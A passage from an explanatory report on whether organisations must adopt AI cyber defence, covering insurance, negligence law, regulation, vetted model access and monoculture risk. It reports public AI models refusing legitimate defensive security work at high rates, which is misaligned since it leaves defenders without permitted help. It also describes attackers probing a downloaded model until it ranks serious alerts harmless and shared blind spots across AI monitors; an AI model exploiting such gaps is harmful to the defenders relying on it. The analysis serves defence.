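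Exclusions can cancel the benefit of AI defence for the organisation that buys it. Suppose the utility's policy pays $3 million of the $4 million cost of an intrusion but excludes losses that an AI tool causes. Without AI defence, the utility faces a 5% chance of paying the remaining $1 million, or $50,000 a year on average. AI defence cuts the chance to 3% and the average to $30,000. But it also adds a 0.5% chance that someone hijacks the tool and causes a $4 million loss, which the utility would bear in full, adding $20,000 a year on average. The utility's average annual loss is therefore still $50,000, not counting the cost of the software.

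The insurer's expected claims fall from $150,000 to $90,000, so it gains $60,000 a year from a purchase that does nothing for its customer. It could pass on part of that gain as a discount. It could also cover hijackings on the same terms as other intrusions, which would cost it $15,000 and make the tool worth $15,000 a year to the utility. An insurer that wanted its customers to adopt AI defence would have to offer some incentive of this kind.

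The think tank CSIS argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers now regulate AI "by withdrawal", since many businesses treat uninsurable activities as forbidden. For cyber defence, that would make going without AI look safer even where adopting it would reduce risk.

### Questionnaires from customers

Households can't switch to another water utility, so they have little power over its security. The engineering contractor is in a much weaker position than the utility, because any of the dozens of utilities it works for can drop it.

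A customer usually starts by sending the supplier a security questionnaire, then writes the answers into the contract, often with a duty to report breaches and a right to audit. A supplier that gave a false answer may be liable to the customer even if no regulator ever looked at it. Customers have good reason to check, because Verizon's 2026 data breach study, cited by Tevora, found outside companies involved in 48% of breaches, compared with 30% the year before.

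Sahlberg told Hinton that these reviews include a growing number of questions about AI. His clients see certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, as one way to answer them all at once. However, only 4% of the security professionals in Tevora's survey said the standard applied to them. Tevora sells compliance services, so it benefits when companies worry about these questions.

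The model of interdependent security predicts that partners will press Abstainers to adopt. But the questions Sahlberg describes mostly put pressure on adopters, who have to explain which AI they use and who controls it. A customer worried about slow suppliers would ask how many minutes they need to cut off a stolen login at night. Customers have reason to ask that after the ConnectWise breach, and an Abstainer with good fixed rules could answer it. Contract clauses that specifically require AI defence are still only a prediction.

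### Tugs without radios

A court can impose an obligation after the fact, even if no rule, insurer or contract had mentioned it. In the classic American example, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a storm sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver, and the owners of the barges and cargo sought compensation.

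Most tug owners didn't supply radio receivers, so the defendants could argue that they had done what their trade did. The federal appeals court in New York rejected this argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Judge Learned Hand accepted in the court's opinion that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* (1932) shows later courts quoting this passage.

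He didn't need to go that far to decide the case. He found no settled custom about receivers, since some operators had them and others didn't, and he was willing to say that those who had them were right and the rest too slack. That is more worrying for an Abstainer than the famous sentence, because a claimant could succeed without showing that an entire industry had been careless. The claimant would only need to show that some similar organisations had thought AI defence necessary and persuade the court to agree with them.

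Later courts have used *The T.J. Hooper* with some restraint. A federal court in Ohio said in 1972 that judges override an industry's custom only when later technology has made the custom negligent, according to a passage reproduced by vLex (1932). A New York court cited the case in 2000 in a dispute over a refrigerated shipment, where an expert conceded that a trucker couldn't ignore temperature instructions just because they were missing from the shipping document.

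Radio was also an easier case than AI defence. A receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, a stranger couldn't use it to take over the tug, and other tugs that heard the forecasts had taken shelter. There is not yet comparable evidence that organisations with AI defence avoid breaches that hit similar organisations without it. A claimant suing the utility today would do better to cite an exposed pump controller or a missing update than a lack of AI defence. No court appears to have held an organisation negligent for not having it.

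### The Hand formula

Hand gave a more exact test in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept somebody aboard. Under Hand's test, the owner is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L), or B < P × L.

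Most precautions only reduce the probability, so the right comparison is with the reduction:

B < (P without the precaution − P with it) × L

Suppose AI defence costs $60,000 a year and halves the risk of a breach that would cost other people $2 million.

| Situation | Yearly risk without AI defence | Expected loss that AI defence prevents | Cost of AI defence | Negligent to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
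| Ordinary attackers | 4% | $40,000 | $60,000 | No |
| Attackers with AI | 10% | $100,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Attackers with AI, after basic measures have halved the risk | 5% | $50,000 | $60,000 | No |
| Ordinary attackers, cheaper software | 4% | $40,000 | $30,000 | Yes |

At the original price, refusing becomes negligent once the risk passes 6%. Between the first two rows, the board becomes negligent without changing anything, because attackers bought better tools. In the last row, it becomes negligent because a vendor cut its price.

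At a 4% risk, AI defence prevents $40,000 of the $80,000 expected loss, which is less than its $60,000 cost. It is easy to compare the cost with the whole $80,000 by mistake and conclude that AI defence is worth buying.

The third row is the Abstainer's best answer. If basic measures bring the risk down to 5%, refusing AI is reasonable again, so the utility should keep records of the measures it took and its estimates. Under the same formula, halving a 10% risk with basic measures is worth up to $100,000 a year, so a board that refused both AI and basic measures would be hard to defend.

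The burden should include the hazards of AI. If the tool adds a 1% chance of an equally costly breach, its burden rises from $60,000 to $80,000 and the threshold from 6% to 8%. L mainly covers harm to other people, so if half of the $2 million loss fell on the utility itself, AI defence would prevent only $50,000 of other people's losses even at a 10% risk, and refusing it would not be negligent.

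A claimant also has to prove that the missing precaution caused the loss, normally by showing that this is more likely than not. A tool that halves the risk would have had a 50% chance of stopping a given breach, which falls just short of that standard. In practice, a claimant would argue from the details of the attack, for instance that the intruder triggered an alert that nobody read for three hours. American judges rarely give juries the formula, and nobody knows P precisely, so the formula is much better at explaining the direction in which legal duties move than at predicting a verdict.

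### "State of the art" in European law

European law sets out a similar comparison in advance. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to protect personal data at a level appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost, the nature of their processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. Article 21 of NIS2, the EU's directive on network security in sectors such as energy, health and drinking water, has the same structure. It also lists measures every covered organisation must take, including incident handling, supply-chain security and, where appropriate, multi-factor login.

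AI isn't on that list, but the directive's preamble says that covered organisations should, where appropriate, seek to integrate AI or machine learning to improve their security. A preamble guides how courts read a law but creates no duty by itself.

German law has used the phrase "state of the art" for decades, for a standard above the generally accepted rules of technology, which most practitioners already follow, and below the latest state of science. A measure can therefore be state of the art without being the newest available, and before most organisations use it, once it has been shown to work in practice. Endpoint monitoring has probably reached that point, while AI that disconnects machines by itself is harder to place because there is little evidence that it works. Even a state-of-the-art measure isn't automatically compulsory, because the law also takes its cost into account.

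European organisations face a burden that American defendants usually don't. In a 2023 case about hacked Bulgarian tax records, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation must prove its security measures were appropriate, although a breach alone doesn't prove they were inadequate. A European utility that refused AI defence would have to explain why its other measures were enough. It must already weigh the available measures against its risks, and would be wise to write that assessment down. It would have a duty to buy AI defence only if a regulator or court found that nothing else was adequate.

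### What British financial regulators have said

British financial regulators have come closest to explicitly calling for AI defence. On 15 May 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury told firms that they "should consider adopting automated and AI-enabled defences" to work at a speed comparable to AI-driven attacks. They added in a closing note that the statement is not intended to introduce new expectations. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), nevertheless sees it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. A bank that ignored the statement would not break a new rule, but a supervisor might well ask for minutes showing that its board had considered such defences.

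On 19 November the regulators published a more detailed set of practices, which Financial News covers in *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have* (2026). They want firms to watch continuously for weaknesses, starting with systems that face the internet, and to install updates automatically where feasible. Firms may use AI for this but must check its results, because it can give different answers to the same question. The regulators added that having advanced AI "does not automatically create or enhance effective cyber defence". The practices are not binding, and a formal consultation on cyber resilience, which runs until 26 February 2027, does not include the AI practices.

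The pressure may come from testing. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, which examines how financial institutions would cope with serious cyber incidents. If the test simulated an intrusion that reaches administrator control in an hour, a bank that relies on a technician who needs an hour to respond after the alert would fail, as the utility did in the Saturday-night example. Its supervisor would then expect it to fix the problem.

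The bank would then have to automate containment. If the simulated intruder varied its methods too much for fixed rules, the bank might pass only by using AI, although no regulator had ordered it to buy any. The regulators' November advice would then also bind the bank in practice, because they want human oversight that is "capable of changing outcomes", which is hard to provide when a person has only minutes to intervene.

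## Who can obtain the strongest AI defences

A bank that needs AI to pass its stress test can choose from only a few companies whose models are good enough. AISI's tests suggest that a defender can't make up for using an older model by running it for longer, so pressure to adopt AI tends to become pressure to buy from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

Organisations that buy from a familiar security firm may still end up relying on an AI developer's model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, from August, describes building Mythos into tools that defenders already use. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the world will spend $51.3 billion on AI cybersecurity this year, nearly double last year's $25.9 billion.

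However, the developers choose who can buy their strongest cyber models, and being able to pay isn't enough. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described this in June as a new centre of power, because access to models now gives a security company an advantage that used to come mostly from talent, data and infrastructure.

### From Glasswing to open applications

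In April, Anthropic decided that its model Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release and gave access only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. By June the partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws.

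Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, 2,500 times as many as the imagined water utility supplies. Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations by then, and wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

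Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has safeguards that limit work in risky areas, but only vetted customers can get Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work. Customers can still use those models to review code, repair known flaws and sort alerts, but may be blocked when they ask a model to prove that a flaw is exploitable or to break into their own network.

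Anthropic had already been easing these restrictions for vetted security teams on some of its Opus and Sonnet models, with a single level of access. On 6 October it added Mythos models and split the scheme into tiers. *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, and Glasswing's members are moving into the top one.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
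| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Organisations whose teams do offensive testing | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations authorised to test such systems | None, and the US government takes part in the review |

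The utility could plausibly get Defense Access, since Anthropic lists critical infrastructure operators among the intended users. It would have to use multi-factor login and replace its access keys every week. From 15 December it will also need phishing-resistant login, which few organisations have. Anthropic keeps participants' data by default to check for misuse, and the board had refused AI partly to keep the utility's network data off other companies' servers.

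Defense Access does not cover testing a network for unusual routes to administrator control, the job for which AI has the clearest advantage over ordinary automation. This is penetration testing, which requires Red Team Access. To get it, an in-house team has to show proof of a security programme and evidence of its skill, such as offensive security certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test. Two technicians who also handle general IT support are unlikely to have any of this.

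They could hire a testing firm instead. The firm needs its own Red Team Access and separate approval to use it for customers, and it may hand over only finished work that its staff have reviewed. This might suit the board fairly well because no AI would remain on the network after the test, though the firm would still send information about the network to Anthropic.

Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In April it suggested that an independent body might be the right organisation to run large security projects of this kind. For now Anthropic both sells the model and vets the buyers, and some of its launch partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, compete with security firms that had to wait for access.

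OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue covers defensive tasks such as reviewing code and investigating incidents, and Daybreak Red covers simulated attacks. OpenAI released its newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, first to a few approved Red customers on 5 November. Shao reports that researchers used the model to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to build working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The Linux attacks work only once an intruder has a foothold on the machine. Google's similar Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

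Vetting matters because the public versions also refuse legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates. OpenAI says approved users get fewer refusals because it adjusts the filters once it knows who is asking.

### What other governments have

Less is public about governments outside the United States. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access to Mythos Preview, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). OpenAI gave an earlier cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the UK's AISI and its American counterpart for evaluation. Evaluation lets British officials measure what a model can do, but it doesn't by itself give British hospitals the model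 to defend their networks.

US government bodies have an easier route. OpenAI promised every verified government entity Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price, and said they could request Red at the full price. A city-owned water utility would probably count as a government entity.

The US government can also take access away. After Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, the government issued an export control directive suspending all access to both. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A foreign agency that relied on Mythos 5 would have lost it without any say in the decision, even if it had good relations with Anthropic.

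### The case for letting defenders go first

Differential access is a policy in which a developer decides who can use an AI model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. The argument for it is that any capability is hard to keep from attackers for long. They can steal a model, build their own, or wait for open-weight models, which now trail the best closed ones by about five months. A developer that withholds a strong model from everybody therefore only delays attacks, without helping defenders prepare. If trusted defenders get the model first, they can use the delay to find and repair flaws.

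How tightly a developer should restrict access to a model depends on what the model can do. A developer can promote a weak tool to everyone and vet the users of a stronger one. It would offer the most dangerous models only to a few users, chosen for how much depends on them and whether they can handle the tool safely. Much depends on the utility, but it is poorly equipped to handle such a tool safely. For organisations like it, supporters of differential access suggest subsidies, outside service providers, or a trusted operator who runs the model and tests other people's networks on request.

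Restricting access leaves everyone else exposed in the meantime. How much this matters depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to the public in April, the utility and its attackers would have got it on the same day. An experienced gang could have put it to use within days, while the utility's two busy technicians would have needed months. The utility was probably safer with neither side having it. A competent security firm that could have used the model at once, but didn't know the right people at Anthropic, has a much stronger case against the restriction.

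Organisations left out still receive the upstream fixes that Glasswing's partners produce. But most intrusions don't begin with a software flaw, and these fixes do little about stolen passwords, forgotten remote logins and badly configured controllers. Some gangs may also turn to these organisations as other targets become harder to attack.

The head start has been short. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Moonshot had one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in less than six months. Two hundred organisations with a few months' lead can also find flaws much faster than the rest of the world can install the repairs. When it announced its Cyber Mission in October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

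### Adoption by size of firm

Most organisations had no AI defence at all before any of this began. On 26 October 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, published figures for 2025 on businesses that use AI to secure their computer systems. Nordqvist (2026), in *Large businesses are far more likely to use AI for cybersecurity*, reports them:

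| Businesses | Share using AI for security in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Large | 26.7% |
| Medium-sized | 9.6% |
| Small | 3.7% |
| All | 5.3% |

The overall share rose from about 4.3% in 2024 to 5.3%, an increase of 23.2%. The share varies almost as much by industry as by size, from 18.1% in information and communication to 2.1% in hotels and restaurants.

Firms reported only whether they used AI, and the OECD did not measure how well it protected them, so the table does not rank who is safe. Gibson (2026), in *As business turns to AI for cybersecurity, individuals expand privacy protection*, reports another OECD figure, that 17.7% of enterprises had a security incident in 2023. This figure doesn't show whether AI users were safer either, because it covers an earlier year and doesn't separate them from non-users.

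The figures probably understate use, because much endpoint protection contains machine learning and an owner who bought it as antivirus software may well have answered no. They are also old for this market, since they describe the year before Mythos Preview.

These figures also don't directly show why firms abstain. The 5.3% of businesses that used AI for security were about a quarter of those that used AI for anything, so about 21% used AI in some way. Out of 100 businesses, then, roughly 5 used AI for security, 16 used it only for other things, and 79 reported no AI use. The 16 can't have objected to AI as such, but they may have had no one to run a security tool or not known that they needed one. A principled refusal like that of the utility's board is probably rare.

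### Operators who cannot adopt

Small water, power and emergency-care operators have the least choice. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that critical infrastructure organisations have long been short of budget, staff and time for defence. OpenAI's plan, set out in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, commits $1 billion to subsidised models, training and technical support for essential services around the world.

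The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems. If OpenAI spent the whole billion dollars on them, each would get a single payment of $20,000. That would cover two months of the $120,000 a year that the imagined utility might pay for the software and a person to run it. But the water systems must share the money with hospitals, electricity providers and local governments, in America and abroad.

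Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, launched in October, includes on-site engineers as well as models. Adding engineers comes closer to providing what a utility with two technicians lacks, but they are much harder to supply in large numbers than model credits. Even good engineers with good models would leave some of the problem unsolved. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of infrastructure systems as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

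The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, is running the Fragile Foundations Sprint, a 100-day project that began on 3 September and is due to deliver its results on 10 December. *Fragile Foundations* (Ellis, 2026) describes the intended beneficiaries as "cyber-poor", a term from Josh Corman, who developed the project. Corman means that these operators lack incentives, information or resources, not that they are incompetent. A rural water utility may have excellent engineers but nobody who knows about network security. It may also run thirty-year-old controllers whose maker has gone out of business, so advice to install updates faster is useless to it.

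Corman argues that these operators face threats from computers, but that for now most of the fixes come from engineering. An operator that can't afford to protect a connection may do better to remove it, or at least to practise running for a day without the internet. These measures don't require AI, so the sprint could help an operator that refuses AI on principle as much as one that can't afford it.

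Volunteers in five groups study which failures would hurt people most, how to involve the suppliers that small operators depend on, what plain advice to give the operators, which policies would help, and whether any unconventional measures are acceptable. The last group considers ideas such as disabling insecure devices with software before attackers can use them, and repairing other people's systems without permission. It scores each idea on whether it is lawful, ethical, effective and fast enough. These ideas are uncomfortable for an Abstainer, because an outsider who repairs the utility's controllers without consent overrules its board far more completely than an insurer or regulator could.

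### Running a model of one's own

The utility can adopt AI without anyone's permission by downloading an open-weight model. Nobody can withdraw the model afterwards through company policy or export controls, and no supplier sees the logs. Users can also remove the safeguards, so the model won't refuse to test the utility's own network. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, a defender whom Anthropic turned away can have roughly the AI capability that Glasswing's members had in the summer.

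The main difficulty with the strongest open-weight models is running them, because they are very large. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, these take up about 500 gigabytes of fast memory, far more than an ordinary graphics card holds, so an organisation needs a server with several specialised cards to run the model.

If such a server cost $200,000 and lasted four years, and looking after it took a quarter of a technician's time, worth $25,000 a year, the utility would pay $75,000 a year before electricity. If it instead used Anthropic's model to sort 100 alerts a day, and the model read 20,000 tokens and wrote 1,000 for each alert, it would pay $20 a day at Mythos 5.2's list price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. That is $7,300 a year, about a tenth of the cost of running its own server.

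There are cheaper ways to get part of it:

- Twenty utilities could share the server, at $3,750 each. That is less than Anthropic's price, but the shared machine would hold logs from twenty networks and become a target itself.
- The utility could rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. Several companies can offer the same model, so it could change hosts fairly easily, but its data would leave the building.
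- It could run a small model on one good workstation. A small open-weight model in 2026 is probably at least as good as the assistant that helped novices in Microsoft's 2023 trial.

The third option seems best for sorting alerts, which doesn't require the strongest model available. Searching for unusual routes through the network does require it, along with somebody who can stop the model before it freezes a pump controller. A testing firm is better suited to that search, perhaps one that runs an open-weight model on its own machines if the board still objects to Anthropic.

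A utility that runs an open-weight model still depends partly on suppliers. It can keep its copy forever, but a copy from 2026 will look weak against the attackers of 2028, and the utility can replace it only if someone keeps publishing weights. Moonshot and DeepSeek, which publish some of the strongest open-weight models, are Chinese companies, and an American utility's insurer or regulator may object more to using their models than to having no AI at all.

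An attacker can also download the model that the utility uses. The attacker can then privately test thousands of misleading account names and log entries on it, for a few dollars, until one gets a serious alert ranked as harmless. Testing against a closed model means sending the attempts to the supplier, who may notice. The utility can make such testing harder by keeping its choice of model secret, and it can limit the damage by leaving containment to fixed rules.

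## How shared suppliers create shared failures

An attacker who learns how to fool the AI model at one utility can fool it at every other organisation that runs the same model. When many organisations rely on the same product or model, and so can fail together, security specialists call it a monoculture, after farms that plant a single crop. The argument about monocultures began over Microsoft Windows, and most of it applies to AI.

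### One operating system for nearly everyone

The argument in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) starts from the worms of the time, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Nimda and Slammer spread very fast because the next computer they reached was usually much like the last. Windows made up 94% of the client software that American consumers bought in 2002, so nearly every computer had the same flaws.

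The report distinguished spare capacity from diversity, two defences that people often confuse. Spare capacity protects against random faults, so a hospital with two identical servers can survive a failed disk. It does not protect against a worm, which enters the second server the same way it entered the first. Geer and colleagues wanted diversity, meaning more than one kind of computer or operating system, to protect against worms. The trade association that published the report had long opposed Microsoft over competition, though it said the report's conclusions were independent. Geer lost his job at a consulting company after the report appeared, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

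Critics objected mainly to the burden of running several systems. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) pointed out that staff with two systems have two sets of flaws to watch, and that patching already reduces the risk of a mass failure. Bradner (2004) agreed that with ten operating systems only about a tenth of an organisation would be at risk from any one flaw, but doubted that anybody could find more than three to choose from. He called the argument "accurate but irrelevant". Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report against monoculture, had moved some way towards the critics by *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He thought that one system run by experts is far safer than two run by less expert staff, and that two systems are little better than one anyway.

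Part of this disagreement is about which failure matters. Suppose each of two operating systems has an independent 10% chance this year of a flaw that a worm can use. A firm that runs only one of them has a 10% chance of losing all its machines. If it splits its machines between the two, that chance drops to 1%, but the chance that at least one system has such a flaw rises to 19%. The split therefore nearly doubles the risk from a thief who needs to get into only one machine.

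A country can spread its risk more easily than a firm can. If half its firms run one system and half run the other, each firm has only one to learn and still faces a 10% risk, but the chance that all of them are hit in the same year is 1%. No firm gains from this split, so none has a reason to pick the less popular system for the country's sake.

A cheaper kind of diversity comes from automatically varying each copy of the same software. Birman and Schneider (2009) concluded in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that a monoculture combined with this automated diversity is a sensible defence. Microsoft had announced a feature of this kind in 2006 for Windows Vista, which scrambled the arrangement of code in memory. An attack that relies on finding code at a known address then works on some machines and crashes on others, while everyone still runs the same software and installs the same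 patches.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Everyone also shares that repair. On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which caused what was probably the largest computer outage in history.

CrowdStrike's product Falcon watches each machine for signs of intrusion, and the company updates it in two ways. New versions of the program come out every few weeks, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Small files describing newly observed attacks went to everyone at once, several times a day if necessary, regardless of customers' settings.

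At 04:09 UTC CrowdStrike released one of these files, numbered 291, to detect a technique that attackers use to control machines they have entered. The file contained a rule that compared 21 pieces of information about an event, but Falcon's program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the twenty-first, it read memory outside the list and crashed. Earlier rules of the same type had accepted any value in the last position, so the program had never tried to read it, and no test had caught the mismatch. The software that checked new files before release was also written on the assumption that there would be 21.

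Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a crash stops the whole machine instead of just closing one program. Falcon also starts early when Windows boots, so each machine restarted, loaded the same faulty file and crashed again. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but a machine stuck in this loop usually could not run long enough to download the correction.

Somebody therefore had to go to most of the machines, start each one in recovery mode and delete the file. Many had encrypted disks, which first required a long recovery key, and some organisations had stored those keys on servers that were also down. Microsoft put the number of affected machines at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows computers. At fifteen minutes each, repairing them would take over two million hours, or about a thousand working years. If the imagined water utility had run Falcon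 on a Windows computer at each of its thirty pumping stations, two technicians working separately would have needed fifteen hours to repair them all, at an hour per station including driving.

The 1% included many airlines, hospitals and banks, because large organisations buy this sort of protection. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its own loss at $500 million. Ten days after the update, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its customers' Windows machines were back online.

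CrowdStrike then added the missing check on the length of the list, tested its files more widely, and began releasing them in stages, starting with a small group of machines. Customers can now choose how soon they receive the files. Microsoft built a way to send repairs to computers that cannot start, and told security firms that work closely with Windows to roll out updates gradually. In 2025 it began testing a way for those firms' products to run outside the kernel.

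A staged release gives attackers more time, but the added risk can be small. At the 5% daily risk assumed earlier for a site with an unrepaired PHP flaw, waiting an extra hour adds about 0.2%. If CrowdStrike had first released its July 2024 update to one machine in a hundred, it could have limited the crashes to 85,000.

Organisations without Falcon kept working, and so did Macs and Linux machines. This counts in favour of the Abstainer, which is less likely to be down when its neighbours' security supplier fails. A utility whose computers still work can take calls for a neighbouring utility whose computers don't.

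More repairs mean more chances for this kind of accident. Over six days in November 2026, Microsoft's email failed, the US aviation regulator grounded every flight in the country, and the National Security Agency's classified internal network went down, along with services at Workday, Chase, United and Apple. All of them denied that hackers were responsible, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes most of the failures to a faulty upgrade or fix. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, connects some of the outages to the rush to repair flaws that AI had found. The critics of 2003 were right that a monoculture needs only one patch, but they gave less thought to the damage a faulty patch could do.

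### Five monitors with the same blind spot

The CrowdStrike fault was an ordinary programming error, and it was obvious because computers across the world showed blue screens. If many organisations rely on one AI model to spot intruders, a shared failure may go unnoticed because they all miss the same attack.

Suppose an organisation has five AI monitors, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the probability that all five miss the same attack is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If half of each monitor's misses instead come from a blind spot that all five share, the 5% of attacks in that blind spot all get through. The five together then miss slightly more than 5% of attacks, or about 5,000 in 100,000. One monitor alone would miss 10,000, so adding the other four only halves the number of missed attacks.

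Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula from the study of software reliability that shows where the extra misses come from. He wrote it for an AI that creates flaws in code and another that fails to notice them, but it works for two monitors as well:

chance that both miss = (chance that A misses) × (chance that B misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive if A tends to miss the same attacks as B. It can be positive even for monitors that have nothing in common, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. If each monitor independently misses 2% of the easier half of attacks and 18% of the harder half, each misses 10% overall, but both miss the same attack 1.64% of the time, rather than the 1% expected if their overall misses were independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found the same effect in people's work in the 1980s, when they had 27 programmers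 or teams write the same program separately. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

AI models add to this because most developers train them on much the same material from the public internet. A model whose training data rarely includes a technique tends to treat that technique as unremarkable. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call the result "monoculture collapse". Ghanem lists six things that two systems may share, including training data, an ancestor model, the developer's training methods, and the tools and prompts around the model. Buying from a second vendor changes the developer and perhaps the ancestor model, but the training data usually still overlaps.

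Adding a different kind of monitor may therefore help more than adding another good model. Two of the models above, with half of their misses shared, together miss 5.3% of attacks. One of them paired with a crude fixed rule that misses 40% would miss only 4%, provided the rule's misses are unrelated to the model's. In practice they will be somewhat related, since a patient intruder is hard for both to catch. But a rule that suspends any contractor account that tries to access unfamiliar machines at night applies whether or not the model flags the activity.

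Diversity has a drawback here too, because it can increase false alarms. If any monitor can raise the alarm and each wrongly flags ten of the utility's 10,000 monthly logins, five monitors that err independently will wrongly flag about fifty logins, compared with ten for five monitors with identical errors.

### How often models are wrong together

The 50% overlap in that example was invented. Researchers have measured the real overlap on several tasks, but rarely on intrusions.

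The best evidence that a large panel of AI judges is little better than a small one comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), in which nine models judged the same 1,000 or so items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item on average. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, making the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. In half of the unanimous mistakes, the judges found a contradiction between texts where there was none.

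*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers many more models, using two public collections of test results. When two models both got a question wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. This was true of every pair of models in one collection and 97.5% of pairs in the other. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, so an organisation that buys the two best models on the market may get less diversity than one that buys a good model and a mediocre one.

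Two other results on shared errors are harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. That figure overstates the problem, because an unexpected outcome pushes all forecasters' errors in the same direction. Two people who answer "50%" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several Claude models confidently gave some of the same wrong answers to hard science questions, but it used only 46 questions and the overlap was not statistically significant.

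How often models fail together also depends on the kind of task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and counted the questions that all of them got wrong, because no method of voting or choosing between models can correct those. Hardly any multiple-choice questions fell into this group, but far more did when the models had to write their own answers in mathematics, code and science. For these written answers, the count was 2.5 to 8.3 times what the correlations between pairs of models had predicted. The same science questions could show either pattern, depending on whether the models saw a list of options.

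With 67 models and four options, at least one model will usually pick the right answer by luck, so the multiple-choice result is less reassuring than it looks. Sorting alerts into harmless and serious is like multiple choice, but working out how an intruder might combine three trivial mistakes is open-ended, and in that kind of task every model on the market could miss the same route.

### Why more copies do not help

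Two economists in the Federal Reserve system have turned the problem into a theorem. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, consider a group of AI monitors that watch the same activity and average their readings. Each reading is noisy, and the noise has a variance of σ². Any two monitors' noise has a correlation of r. The average of N monitors then has this variance:

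σ² × ((1 − r)/N + r)

The first part shrinks as monitors join the group, because averaging cancels the errors they make separately. The second part, r, doesn't depend on N, so the variance never falls below rσ² however many monitors there are. Nagaraj and Lee call this a defensive monoculture.

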